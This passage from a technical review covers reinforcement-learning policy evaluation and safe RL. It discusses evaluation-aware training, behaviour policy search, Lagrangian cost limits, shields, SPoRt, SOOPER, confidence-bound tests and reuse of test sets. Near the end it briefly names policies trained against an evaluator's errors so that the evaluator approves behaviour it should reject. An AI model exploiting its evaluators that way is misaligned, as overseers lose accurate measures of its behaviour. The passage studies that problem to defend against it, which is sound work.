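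They tested the tradeoff between return and error in the games. First they trained an evaluator on all the policies from an ordinary training run, froze it, and trained new policies against it. A larger β lowered both the error and the return, as the proof predicts. When they let the evaluator keep learning alongside the policy, returns stayed close to those of ordinary training and the error generally remained low.

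They then compared the learned evaluator with four off-policy estimators: fitted Q-evaluation, the doubly robust estimator, and trajectory and per-decision importance sampling. These estimators used the deployment runs logged during training. In all three games, the learned evaluator had a lower error than all four on the evaluation-aware policy. With β = 0.01, it also had a lower error than they did on an ordinarily trained policy, and the evaluation-aware policy earned almost as much reward as the ordinary one.

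The table shows the results for the robot tasks. Each error is the mean absolute error in the estimated value of a state, given with its standard error.

| Policy and evaluation method | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, fitted Q-evaluation | 29.19 ± 4.76 | 62.22 ± 3.49 | 46.58 ± 5.94 |
| Ordinary policy, per-decision importance sampling | 5.28 ± 0.66 | 37.33 ± 8.12 | 28.38 ± 5.48 |
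| Ordinary policy, doubly robust | 7.29 ± 1.94 | 35.30 ± 2.87 | 15.80 ± 5.74 |
| Evaluation-aware policy, learned evaluator | 4.18 ± 0.49 | 13.90 ± 0.26 | 16.47 ± 6.61 |
| Return of evaluation-aware policy relative to ordinary policy | 105% | 100% | 100% |

The policies lost no noticeable reward, but their evaluations were clearly more accurate than the best off-policy estimator's only in Reacher, where the error fell by more than half. In HalfCheetah, the error was 1.10 lower than with per-decision importance sampling, a difference only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two sets of runs are independent. In Ant, the doubly robust estimator had a slightly lower error, 15.80 against 16.47, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

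### Does the penalty make policies easier to evaluate?

The robot table compares a new policy and a new evaluator with an old policy and old evaluators, so it cannot show which change reduced the error. Another experiment partly separates the effects of the two changes. Deshmukh and colleagues designed it to test whether the method still works when the assessment and deployment environments have different dynamics.

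In deployment, an agent crosses a square with two rectangular obstacles, moving 0.2 units per step towards a goal in the far corner. The assessment environment is an open field without obstacles, where each step covers 0.4 units. The policy runs for three steps from each of four start states, which adds 12 steps to the 1,600 deployment steps in every update. These are the mean absolute errors over 30 seeds, with β = 0.05 for the evaluation-aware policy:

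| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Per-decision importance sampling | Doubly robust | Learned evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.03 | 2.11 | 2.31 | Not reported |
| Evaluation-aware | 4.13 | 1.97 | 2.21 | 1.65 |

The learned evaluator was the most accurate, even though the assessments had no obstacles. The evaluation-aware policy had an average return of −4.78, compared with −4.61 for the ordinary policy, a difference well within the uncertainty. Still, an error of 1.65 is about a third of the size of the return.

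The standard estimators did little better on the evaluation-aware policy than on the ordinary one. The error of per-decision importance sampling fell by 0.14 and that of the doubly robust estimator by 0.10, while the error of fitted Q-evaluation rose by 0.10. The full improvement was 0.46, from 2.11 with per-decision importance sampling on the ordinary policy to 1.65 with the learned evaluator on the evaluation-aware policy. Changing the policy accounts for 0.14 of this and switching to the learned evaluator for the other 0.32, so most of the gain seems to come from the evaluator.

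The penalty may still have a substantial effect, because it makes the policy suit the learned evaluator, not importance sampling. The table omits the error of the same evaluator trained alongside an ordinary policy. If that error were also near 1.65, the penalty would be unnecessary in this task. The appendices plot training runs with β = 0 but describe them only as standard reinforcement learning, without separating the effect of the penalty from that of the evaluator.

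Some of the evaluator's accuracy may come from training on recent data. In the six main tasks, its buffer holds only about five updates' worth of steps, so it learns from policies very similar to the current one. The off-policy estimators used data from all of training, including much older policies. A2C's own value network might predict returns just as well without any assessments. Comparing it with the evaluator would show how much the assessments contribute.

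The comparisons also leave out the simplest alternative, averaging returns from the current policy. The off-policy estimators received no extra runs to match the assessments, because short, undiscounted runs do not fit their formulas. Fifty extra steps would make little difference, since they amount to a quarter of a 200-step run. But every update in the games already includes 6,400 steps with the current policy, enough for 32 runs of that length, and a tester could average their returns without running any extra steps.

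Those deployment runs also limit where the method is useful, because the evaluator needs them to learn how to interpret the assessment results. If training takes place in a simulator, the evaluator learns to predict returns in that simulator. None of the experiments tests whether its predictions hold on a physical machine.

Even in the right environment, the evaluator makes the same prediction for two policies with the same assessment results. If both cross the open field equally well but only one gets stuck on an obstacle, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

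### Rare failures and variable returns

A low average error does not rule out a large error in a few states. Suppose the evaluator is off by 0.1 in 999 start states and by 100 in one. The mean absolute error is only 0.2. Squaring the errors gives the bad state more influence, so that state adds 10 to the mean squared error. But with β = 0.01, this lowers the policy's score by just 0.1, so the incentive to correct the error is small.

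A value estimate is an average, so even a perfect one can hide rare failures. Someone who needs the probability of a crash would have to train the evaluator to predict it, and five short runs would still seldom include a rare crash. The paper lists certification for deployment as future work.

The way training calculates the penalty matters too. The objective uses the policy's true value V, but nobody knows V during training, so the program has to work with returns from individual runs. If it squares the gap between a single return G and the prediction, the expected penalty is

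$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G - \hat{V})^2\right] = (V - \hat{V})^2 + \operatorname{Var}(G)$$

The extra term is harmless when the program trains the evaluator, because the evaluator does not affect the variance of the return. The policy can affect that variance, so it also learns to avoid variable returns.

The following example, which is not from the paper, uses β = 0.05 and an evaluator that predicts every value perfectly. One policy always has a return of 10. Another has a return of 0 or 24 with equal probability, so its value is 12 and its variance is 144.

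| Policy | Value | True evaluation error | Score with the true error | Score with sampled returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 or 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 − 0.05 × 144 = 4.8 |

Both policies are equally evaluable by this evaluator, and the second has the higher value. With sampled returns, training would nevertheless choose the first.

Some developers would welcome that choice. Steadier returns are easier to measure with ordinary test episodes, and consistent performance may be worth some loss of average reward. But this is a preference about risk, and developers should choose it deliberately. To remove the extra term, they can run the policy twice, independently, from the same start state and use (G₁ − V̂)(G₂ − V̂) as the penalty, where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. This penalty averages (V − V̂)² if the prediction does not depend on either run. In the example,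 the product is 144 half the time and −144 the other half, so it averages 0, which is the correct value.

### Changing the data collection instead

Behaviour policy search changes how the tester collects data about a policy without changing the policy itself. In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) search for a different policy to run and correct for the difference with importance sampling. The resulting estimate is unbiased, unlike a learned evaluator's prediction, and the method also works on a policy that has already finished training.

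Running a different policy can give a better estimate of a policy's value than running the policy itself. Suppose a policy takes a shortcut in 1% of episodes and earns 100, and otherwise takes the main road and earns 1. Its value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. But if we run it for 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance that it never takes the shortcut, and we would then estimate its value as 1.

The best policy for collecting data, π_b, makes each episode τ more or less likely in proportion to its return:

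$$P_{\pi_b}(\tau) = \frac{G(\tau)}{J(\pi)}\,P_{\pi}(\tau)$$

In the example, π_b takes the shortcut with probability 0.01 × 100/1.99, or about 50.25%. The weighted return is then 100 × 0.01/0.5025 = 1.99 on the shortcut and 1 × 0.99/0.4975 = 1.99 on the main road, so a single episode gives the exact value. Hanna and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic.

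The formula contains J(π), the quantity the tester wants to know, so nobody can use it directly. Hanna and colleagues therefore start with a copy of the policy under evaluation and change it by gradient descent on the variance of the weighted return wG. With parameters θ, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta} \operatorname{Var}(wG) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[(wG)^2 \sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

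Each update raises the probability of the actions in episodes with a large squared weighted return. The episodes from the search are also used in the final estimate, because each gives an unbiased estimate when correctly weighted.

The researchers tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid with two policies, one from early in training and one from the end. They then collected 100 new episodes with the policy the search had found. The mean squared error was lower than with 100 ordinary episodes, by 85.48% for the early policy and 31.02% for the final one. To match this, ordinary testing would need about 6.9 times as many episodes for the early policy and 1.45 times as many for the final one. These figures exclude the episodes used in the search. When the researchers counted every episode from the start, the method still had a lower error for both policies, but only marginally for the final one, whose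 returns varied much less.

The search also reduced the error in two continuous control tasks, by a lot in one and a little in the other. On a larger grid with random transitions, combining the search with the doubly robust estimator gave an error 56.9% lower than that of a method that used the same model of the environment but ran the original policy.

Behaviour policy search can help only if the policy's own random choices cause some of the variation in returns. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a car task in which a rare event multiplies the rewards by 1,000, and no choice of actions can make that event more common. The method also doesn't help with a deterministic policy, because an episode's weight falls to zero as soon as the data-collecting policy takes a different action, so running the original policy is already the best choice. If the step size is too large, an update can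 produce a policy that collects worse data than ordinary testing would.

Collecting informative data can also be dangerous. A crash with a return of −1,000 has a squared return of one million, so the search for informative data may make crashes more frequent. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) warns that these data-collecting policies have no safety guarantee. It derives a policy that satisfies a safety constraint and still gives estimates with lower variance than ordinary testing. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learns the data-collecting policy from existing logs, without a model of the environment's transitions.

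Searching in a simulator is safe, but the policy it finds may not suit the real environment. In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, changing the transition probabilities to raise each method's variance as much as possible. The 2017 method's variance rose more than that of ordinary testing. The variance rose least for their own method, which searches for a policy that works well under the worst plausible transitions. Their method also had lower variance than ordinary testing when all the methods faced the same changed transitions. The tests used randomly generated decision problems and an inventory task, both much simpler than controlling a robot.

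Data collection of this kind can also be part of training. In *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025), one policy collects data chosen to reduce the variance of the estimated returns, while another learns from those data. The better estimates made learning more stable and reduced the data needed, compared with a policy learning from its own runs. The objective does not reward the policy for becoming more predictable.

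## Constraints and safety tests inside training

A policy can be easy to evaluate and still be dangerous. Safe reinforcement learning builds a limit on harm into training. Some methods charge the policy for the costs it causes, some restrict its actions, and others test a new policy before it takes control. All of them leave something for a verifier to check:

| Method | What it requires | What it limits | What remains to verify |
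|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | A measurable cost and a limit | The average cost, by the end of training | The final policy's cost |
| Shield | A model of the environment | Each action | The model, and the policy together with its shield |
| Safe-by-construction policies | A set of controllers with safety proofs | Every policy that training can produce | The proofs and their assumptions |
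| Test before an update | A current policy and test data | The chance of accepting a worse policy | The test's assumptions and the number of tests |
| Staying close to a safe policy, or falling back on it | A policy already known to be safe | Violations or average cost during training | The safe policy, and any model the method uses |

### Lagrangian training, step by step

Lagrangian training turns the cost limit of a constrained Markov decision process into a penalty that changes during training. The program looks for a policy that maximises

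$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where d is the cost limit and λ, the multiplier, is the price of each unit of cost. Each round has three steps:

1. The program runs the current policy and measures its average cost.
2. It raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α is a step size.
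3. It updates the policy to earn more reward minus λ times the cost.

The developer only has to choose the acceptable cost, and training searches for the penalty that produces it.

A simple invented example shows why the cost may never settle. Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.05, and a multiplier of exactly 1 would hold the cost steady. For each unit the multiplier is above 1, the next policy's cost falls by 20, and for each unit below 1 it rises by 20. Training starts with a cost of 35 and a multiplier of 1:

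| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Multiplier after the update | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

By round 2 the cost is back at the limit, but the multiplier is still 1.5 because it has added up the earlier excess. The next update therefore pushes the cost down to 15. The multiplier then falls for two rounds, the penalty becomes too weak, and the cost climbs again.

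Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to overshoot. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot, the multiplier lagged about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Their solution, PID control, adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing. In the example above, raising the penalty by 0.025 for each unit of current excess shrinks the swings, and the cost in round 7 is about 24.5 instead of 35.

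Tests of PID control have given mixed results. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), it earned about as much reward as ordinary Lagrangian training and entered strongly unsafe states less often. In a small experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), it removed the swings but earned far less reward than the best safe policy.

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate and correct for the disturbances that drive the cost away from its target. They report up to 74% fewer violations. Their method starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually, so early policies may exceed the real limit by design. This matters if training takes place on a physical machine.

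Some newer methods use a neural network to calculate a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the swings worse, partly because the network can also penalise safe states near a hazard.

### When only the average policy meets the limit

In the example, the average cost over the first six rounds is exactly 25, but a developer who stops after round 6 gets a policy with a cost of 35. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual theoretical guarantees apply to a mixture policy, which keeps every policy from training and picks one at random each time it is used. In the example, the mixture meets the limit on average, but a third of its policies have a cost of 35. Storing every policy also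 takes a lot of memory, so in practice people deploy the last one, which the guarantees don't cover.

A better multiplier does not always solve this. Suppose a car can take a fast route with a return of 10 and a cost of 40, or a slow route with a return of 4 and a cost of 10. If the average cost is limited to 25, the best policy takes each route half the time and has an average return of 7. But with any multiplier below 0.2, the penalised reward is highest when the car always takes the fast route, and with any multiplier above 0.2, it is highest when the car always takes the slow one. At exactly 0.2, every mixture of the two scores the same, so maximising the penalised reward does not single out the right mixture.

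In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) saw this kind of switching in a simulated walker that had to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The curve averaged over several seeds looked stable because different runs were at different points in the cycle. Anyone judging such a method should therefore look at the individual runs.

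Some methods have guarantees for the last policy. Moskovitz and colleagues replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path of training inwards towards the solution. They prove that changing only the multiplier's updates this way is not always enough, so the policy's learning algorithm has to change too. Lu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. They prove that their method can reach an error of ε in both return and cost with a number of gradient calculations proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error could take 64 times as many. The proof covers problems small enough to list in a table and one simple class of larger policies. In experiments with neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, the method did about as well as existing ones.

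Even these guarantees concern expected cost, which can be low when some episodes have high costs, as the tests of Lagrangian-trained policies in CORE-RL showed. Developers therefore need to run a new test on the last policy, or on any checkpoint they save from a low point in the cycle, and record the cost of each episode.

### Shields and policies that are safe by construction

A shield checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces the action if it could lead to a violation. Shields and similar safety filters need a model of the environment to predict what would happen next (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025, *SPoRt*).

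Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h can stop in 17 metres, and its shield brakes whenever a wall is 20 metres away. The shield works on a dry road whatever the policy proposes. On a wet road with half the braking force, the car needs 34 metres and hits the wall. A shield that brakes at 40 metres would prevent this, but it would also stop the car in many places where the car could have driven safely. A verifier should test the policy and the shield together under realistic road conditions. If someone may later remove the shield, the policy also needs a test without it.

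Another option is to give the policy only safe choices. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, did this for a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover. At each step, the policy picks one of a fixed set of controllers, each designed to keep the quadcopter within safe limits, instead of controlling the motors directly. Four policies each flew 40 times without violating the limits: the trained policy, two versions of it that made some choices at random, and one that always chose at random. Training improved the average return from −2,353 for random choices to −1,873.

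Forty flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, at 95% confidence, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof. The proof seems to have a gap. It fixes one controller and shows that the quadcopter stays inside a region calculated for that controller, but another controller has a different region, and switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. The random policy switched about 987 times in 1,000 steps without trouble, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a proof. A single region that works for every controller would close the gap. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are exact.

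Sometimes nobody can write down in advance which actions are safe, but a person can recognise them. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduces SABRE for this case. Its running example is a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs. Between episodes, the robot's owner labels actions as safe or unsafe in situations the robot has already seen. SABRE keeps every safety rule that agrees with the labels so far, and lets the robot take only actions that all these rules allow. It then explores towards situations where the rules disagree, and requests labels for those next. The owner can therefore label "drive forward at the top of the stairs" as unsafe without the robot ever trying it.

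Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot takes no unsafe action during training and very probably ends up with a nearly optimal safe policy. The proof requires correct labels, a policy already known to be safe (such as standing still), and a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. The last requirement is the hardest to check. If the true rule depends on whether the floor is wet and none of the candidates includes that condition, all of them could classify a dangerous action as safe.

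### Testing a candidate before it replaces the old policy

High-confidence policy improvement leaves the learning algorithm unconstrained and applies the safety requirement as a test on the policy it produces, like the test Abdelwahed and colleagues used for offline learning. The method trains a candidate policy on one part of the data and uses the other part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. The candidate replaces the current policy only if this bound is above the current policy's value.

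Seldonian algorithms apply the same idea more broadly. The user defines the behaviour to avoid and the acceptable probability of it occurring, and the algorithm may return "no solution found". The requirement can be a cost limit, as in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), where a policy goes into use only if an upper bound on its expected cost is below the limit.

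*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines an algorithm as safe if it proposes a policy below the required performance with probability at most δ, regardless of how its developers tune it. If the guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption, as with Student's t-test, the algorithm is only "semi-safe". An algorithm that rejects every candidate policy meets the definition of "safe". *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) therefore reports both how often a method returns a policy worse than the old one and how often it returns a better one.

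Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the current policy has a known value of 0.70, and the candidate averages 0.76 over n test episodes. Hoeffding's inequality gives this lower bound at 95% confidence:

$$0.76 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The candidate fails with 400 episodes, where the bound is about 0.699, and passes with 500, where it is 0.705. It needs at least 417 episodes to pass.

These figures assume that the test average is exactly 0.76. If each return is 1 for success or 0 for failure, a candidate with a true success rate of 0.76 passes a 500-episode test only about 61% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, this rises to 94%. A developer who runs only the minimum number of episodes will therefore often reject a real improvement.

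The calculation also treats the current policy's value as known. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving system that compares the candidate's lower bound with a plain estimate of the current policy's value. If that estimate is too low, a worse candidate can pass more easily. *Policy Learning with Abstention* avoids this error by putting the confidence bound on the difference between the two policies' values.

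Running a dangerous candidate 500 times on a real machine could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so developers often estimate its value from the current policy's logs. The candidate then has to resemble the current policy, or the importance weights make the bound useless. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a method in which developers mix the new policy with the old one in different proportions and test each mixture. A better estimator allows larger changes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports a Mountain Car experiment in which importance sampling could not be used to accept policies very different from the old one, while the doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements and was about as safe.

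### Repeated tests

A 5% error rate applies to one test. If a developer tests 20 candidates that are all worse than the current policy, each on independent data, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The Bonferroni correction would allow each test an error probability of only 0.25%, which would raise the minimum in the example above from 417 episodes per test to 833. The correction works only if the developer knows the number of tests in advance. That number is unknown for a machine that keeps learning for years, so the error allowed per test must shrink over time, as in a confidence sequence.

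If a developer adjusts the next candidate based on why the last one failed, and then tests it on the same data, the developer is training on the test data. Even a strict correction for running 20 tests may then not be enough.

Mistakes can also accumulate, because each accepted policy becomes the standard for the next test. If a policy with a value of 0.68 replaces one with 0.70, the next candidate only has to beat 0.68. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* describes a driving system that repeats its test in this way, and predicts that performance will rise steadily. But confidence in each step does not justify the same confidence in the whole series. Also comparing every candidate with the original policy would help prevent a slow decline below the starting point.

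Some corrections for testing many candidates are weaker than they appear. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests many policies at once and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those accepted. At a rate of 5%, a batch of 20 accepted policies could contain one bad policy on average. This may be fine for choosing which advertisements to try, but it is a poor standard for driving cars. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) instead uses lower bounds that hold for all candidates together, and keeps the default policy if no candidate shows an improvement. It studies language models that generate several answers and keep the best, and its guarantee is approximate when data is limited.

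### SPoRt: limiting how far a policy can move

SPoRt starts with a policy known to be fairly safe and limits how much more likely a new policy can be to take any action than the original policy. This bounds the new policy's failures before anyone runs it.

The method first runs the safe policy many times to find an upper bound ε_base on its probability of a violation. It then requires the new policy π to satisfy

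$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)} \le \alpha$$

for every action in every state. As in importance sampling, the environment's own probabilities cancel, which leaves one such ratio per step. Any episode of T steps is therefore at most α^T times as likely as before. Adding up all the episodes that contain a violation gives

$$P_{\pi}(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}$$

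If the new policy breaks the ratio limit, the program replaces the policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that satisfy the limit. One test of the safe policy covers every policy within the limit, so repeated updates don't use up the permitted error the way repeated tests do.

Cloete and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the safe policy gave a bound of 0.9%, with 99.99999% confidence. They then trained for speed, with episodes limited to 21 steps, and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes.

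| Ratio limit α | Guaranteed bound on violations | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the safe policy) | 0.9% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | about 10% | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | about 100% | Not stated |
| 100 | None | 12.0 |

A 2% gain in speed thus raised the guaranteed bound more than tenfold, to a level that would allow 100 violations in 1,000 training episodes. The guaranteed bound was far too pessimistic, however, because the upper bound calculated from test episodes stayed near 2.5%, even for the policy trained with α = 100, which was 14% faster than the safe one. A developer who wants that 14% gain has to rely on testing, because the guarantee no longer limits the number of violations.

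When the researchers instead trained a policy without regard for the hazard and applied the ratio limit only afterwards, α = 100 gave 11.3 steps but many more violations. Training with the limit in place therefore reduced violations, even where the formula provided no guarantee.

The method is best suited to short tasks. With 100 steps instead of 21, α would have to be at most about 1.024 to keep the bound at 10%. Cloete and colleagues shortened their episodes by letting the robot choose an action only a tenth as often, which would not suit a machine that needs fast reactions. The safe policy must also vary its actions, because the ratio limit prevents any change to a policy that always takes the same action.

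### SOOPER: handing control back to a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method designed for machines that keep learning after they leave the simulator. SOOPER also starts from a safe policy but allows larger changes, because it can switch back to that policy in the middle of an episode.

The program learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain the model is in each situation. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy:

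$$c_{<t} + \gamma^{t} Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far, Q_c is the pessimistic estimate and d is the budget. If the total is below the budget, the machine takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the safe policy acts. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the model predicts a further discounted cost of 8. With an allowance of 5 for uncertainty, the total is 23 and the action goes ahead. With an allowance of 9, the total is 27 and the safe policy takes over. As the model improves, the allowance shrinks and the new policy can act more often.

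The new policy trains inside the learned model. An episode ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over, and the new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the safe policy would have earned from there. This encourages the new policy to find safe behaviour that outperforms the safe policy. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to collect useful data.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also prove that the average shortfall in return relative to the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. The main assumptions are that the true environment lies within the model's stated uncertainty, that its dynamics are smooth to a known degree, and that the safe policy really is safe. In the experiments, the uncertainty came from disagreement among several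 neural networks. If they are all wrong in the same way, they may agree on a dangerous prediction.

In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy, SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the cost limit on every task. It also earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. It remained safe with random errors of up to 0.25 added to actions on a scale from −1 to 1.

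SOOPER was then trained on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while the measured cost stayed within the limit. In a second experiment, the safe policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

The quality of the safe policy affects how much the machine can learn as well as how safe it is. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method whose fallback was to brake. The braking method stayed within the safety limit but learned more slowly. Versions that trained the new policy from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

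The car results are unusual in this field because they come from learning on a physical machine. But each experiment had only five training runs, and the paper reports their average cost, which can stay within the limit even if one run exceeds it. Even if all five runs stayed within the limit, a 95% confidence bound would still allow up to 45% of future runs to exceed it. For now, the broader safety claim depends on the proof, and a developer with a different machine would have to check that the proof's assumptions hold for that machine.

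## Keeping the final test independent of training

The main argument against building evaluation into training is that an evaluation stops being impartial once its results influence the policy. The results are still useful for choosing and improving a policy, but they tend to overstate how good it is. This can happen in three ways, and each calls for a different safeguard in the final test:

| What happens | Why the score misleads | What the final test needs |
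|---|---|---|
| Developers tune the policy to repeated scores | They keep changes that did well partly by luck | New random draws |
| Training concentrates on the tested scenarios | The policy really is better there, but not elsewhere | New scenarios |
| Training optimises the policy against an evaluator's errors | The evaluator approves of behaviour it should reject | A different measure |

### Reusing the same test cases

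Luck builds up when developers keep using one fixed set of test cases. Suppose the set has n cases and there are k candidate policies, all of them finished before anyone sees a result. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, every one of the k scores is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true success rate. With 10,000 cases and 400 candidates, this margin is about 0.022. Testing 4,000 candidates would raise it only to 0.024.

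The margin no longer holds if developers use earlier results to design later candidates. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that the usual corrections for testing many candidates then fail. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the two rates at which the error can grow, leaving out constant factors:

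$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \ \text{ for candidates fixed in advance}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \ \text{ in the worst case if they depend on earlier results}$$

For 10,000 cases and 400 candidates, these are about 0.02 and 0.2.

A guessing game shows how the larger error arises. Someone writes 10,000 yes-or-no questions and decides the answers by flipping a coin, so nothing can predict the answers to new questions. Then 400 programs guess at random, and the best scores about 51.5% by luck. A developer reverses the votes of every program that scored below 50%, then combines all 400 in a majority vote. After the reversals, the programs are right on about 50.4% of the questions on average. The majority is right on about 56.4% of them, but it would be right on only about half of any new questions.

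This developer is not necessarily cheating. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the procedure resembles ensembling, the ordinary practice of combining several models.

Dwork and colleagues simulated a similar mistake in data analysis. They generated 20,000 examples with random labels and 10,000 random attributes, then used half the examples for training and half for testing. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It was right on more than 63% of the examples in both halves, although no method could be expected to do better than 50% on new examples.

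Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because a simulator can generate new random episodes for every test, so a lucky result in one test doesn't carry over to the next. It does carry over when the test cases are fixed, as with recorded traffic scenes, human-labelled questions, or a short list of random seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best training settings can depend strongly on the seeds used to choose them. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (2021) similarly uses separate runs for choosing settings, training policies and evaluating them. The study trains and tests in the same simulated environments, where scoring a model on the runs used to choose it could be misleading.

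In practice, people seldom overfit a test as badly as the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants repeatedly checked their scores on one test set, and the organisers used another set only once, for the final ranking. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. Their best attack gained about 3 percentage points from 5,000 tests. The gain was small partly because overfitting is harder when each image has 1,000 possible labels.

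But this evidence comes from supervised learning competitions, in which people adjusted their models between tests. A training program that changes a policy thousands of times to raise a score optimizes that score much more aggressively than those people did. The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring about developers who occasionally check a validation score, but not about policies that train on the score itself.

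### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to let developers reuse a hidden test set, known as a holdout, but limit what they learn from it. Their method, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. A developer submits a candidate, and the program calculates its average score on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
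3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, a threshold of 0.04 prevented the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

However, the formal guarantee requires a very large test set. By the paper's formula, keeping 400 answers within 0.05 of the truth at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, would take about 64 million hidden cases. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used much looser ones. Testing each of the 400 candidates on fresh episodes would give the same accuracy with about 1,940 episodes each, or 774,000 in total. A developer with a simulator is therefore better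 off generating new episodes.

The principle is still useful when test cases are scarce, because a test set lasts longer if each result reveals less. The simplest way to apply it is to tell developers only whether a policy passed. If they submit policies until one passes, the hidden cases can influence each new policy only through the fact that all the earlier ones failed, so dividing the permitted error among the attempts is enough. Allowing five attempts with a total error of 5% takes about 54% more cases than allowing one. Dividing the error is no longer enough if the developers also learn which scenarios a policy failed.

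### Practising for the test and satisfying the evaluator

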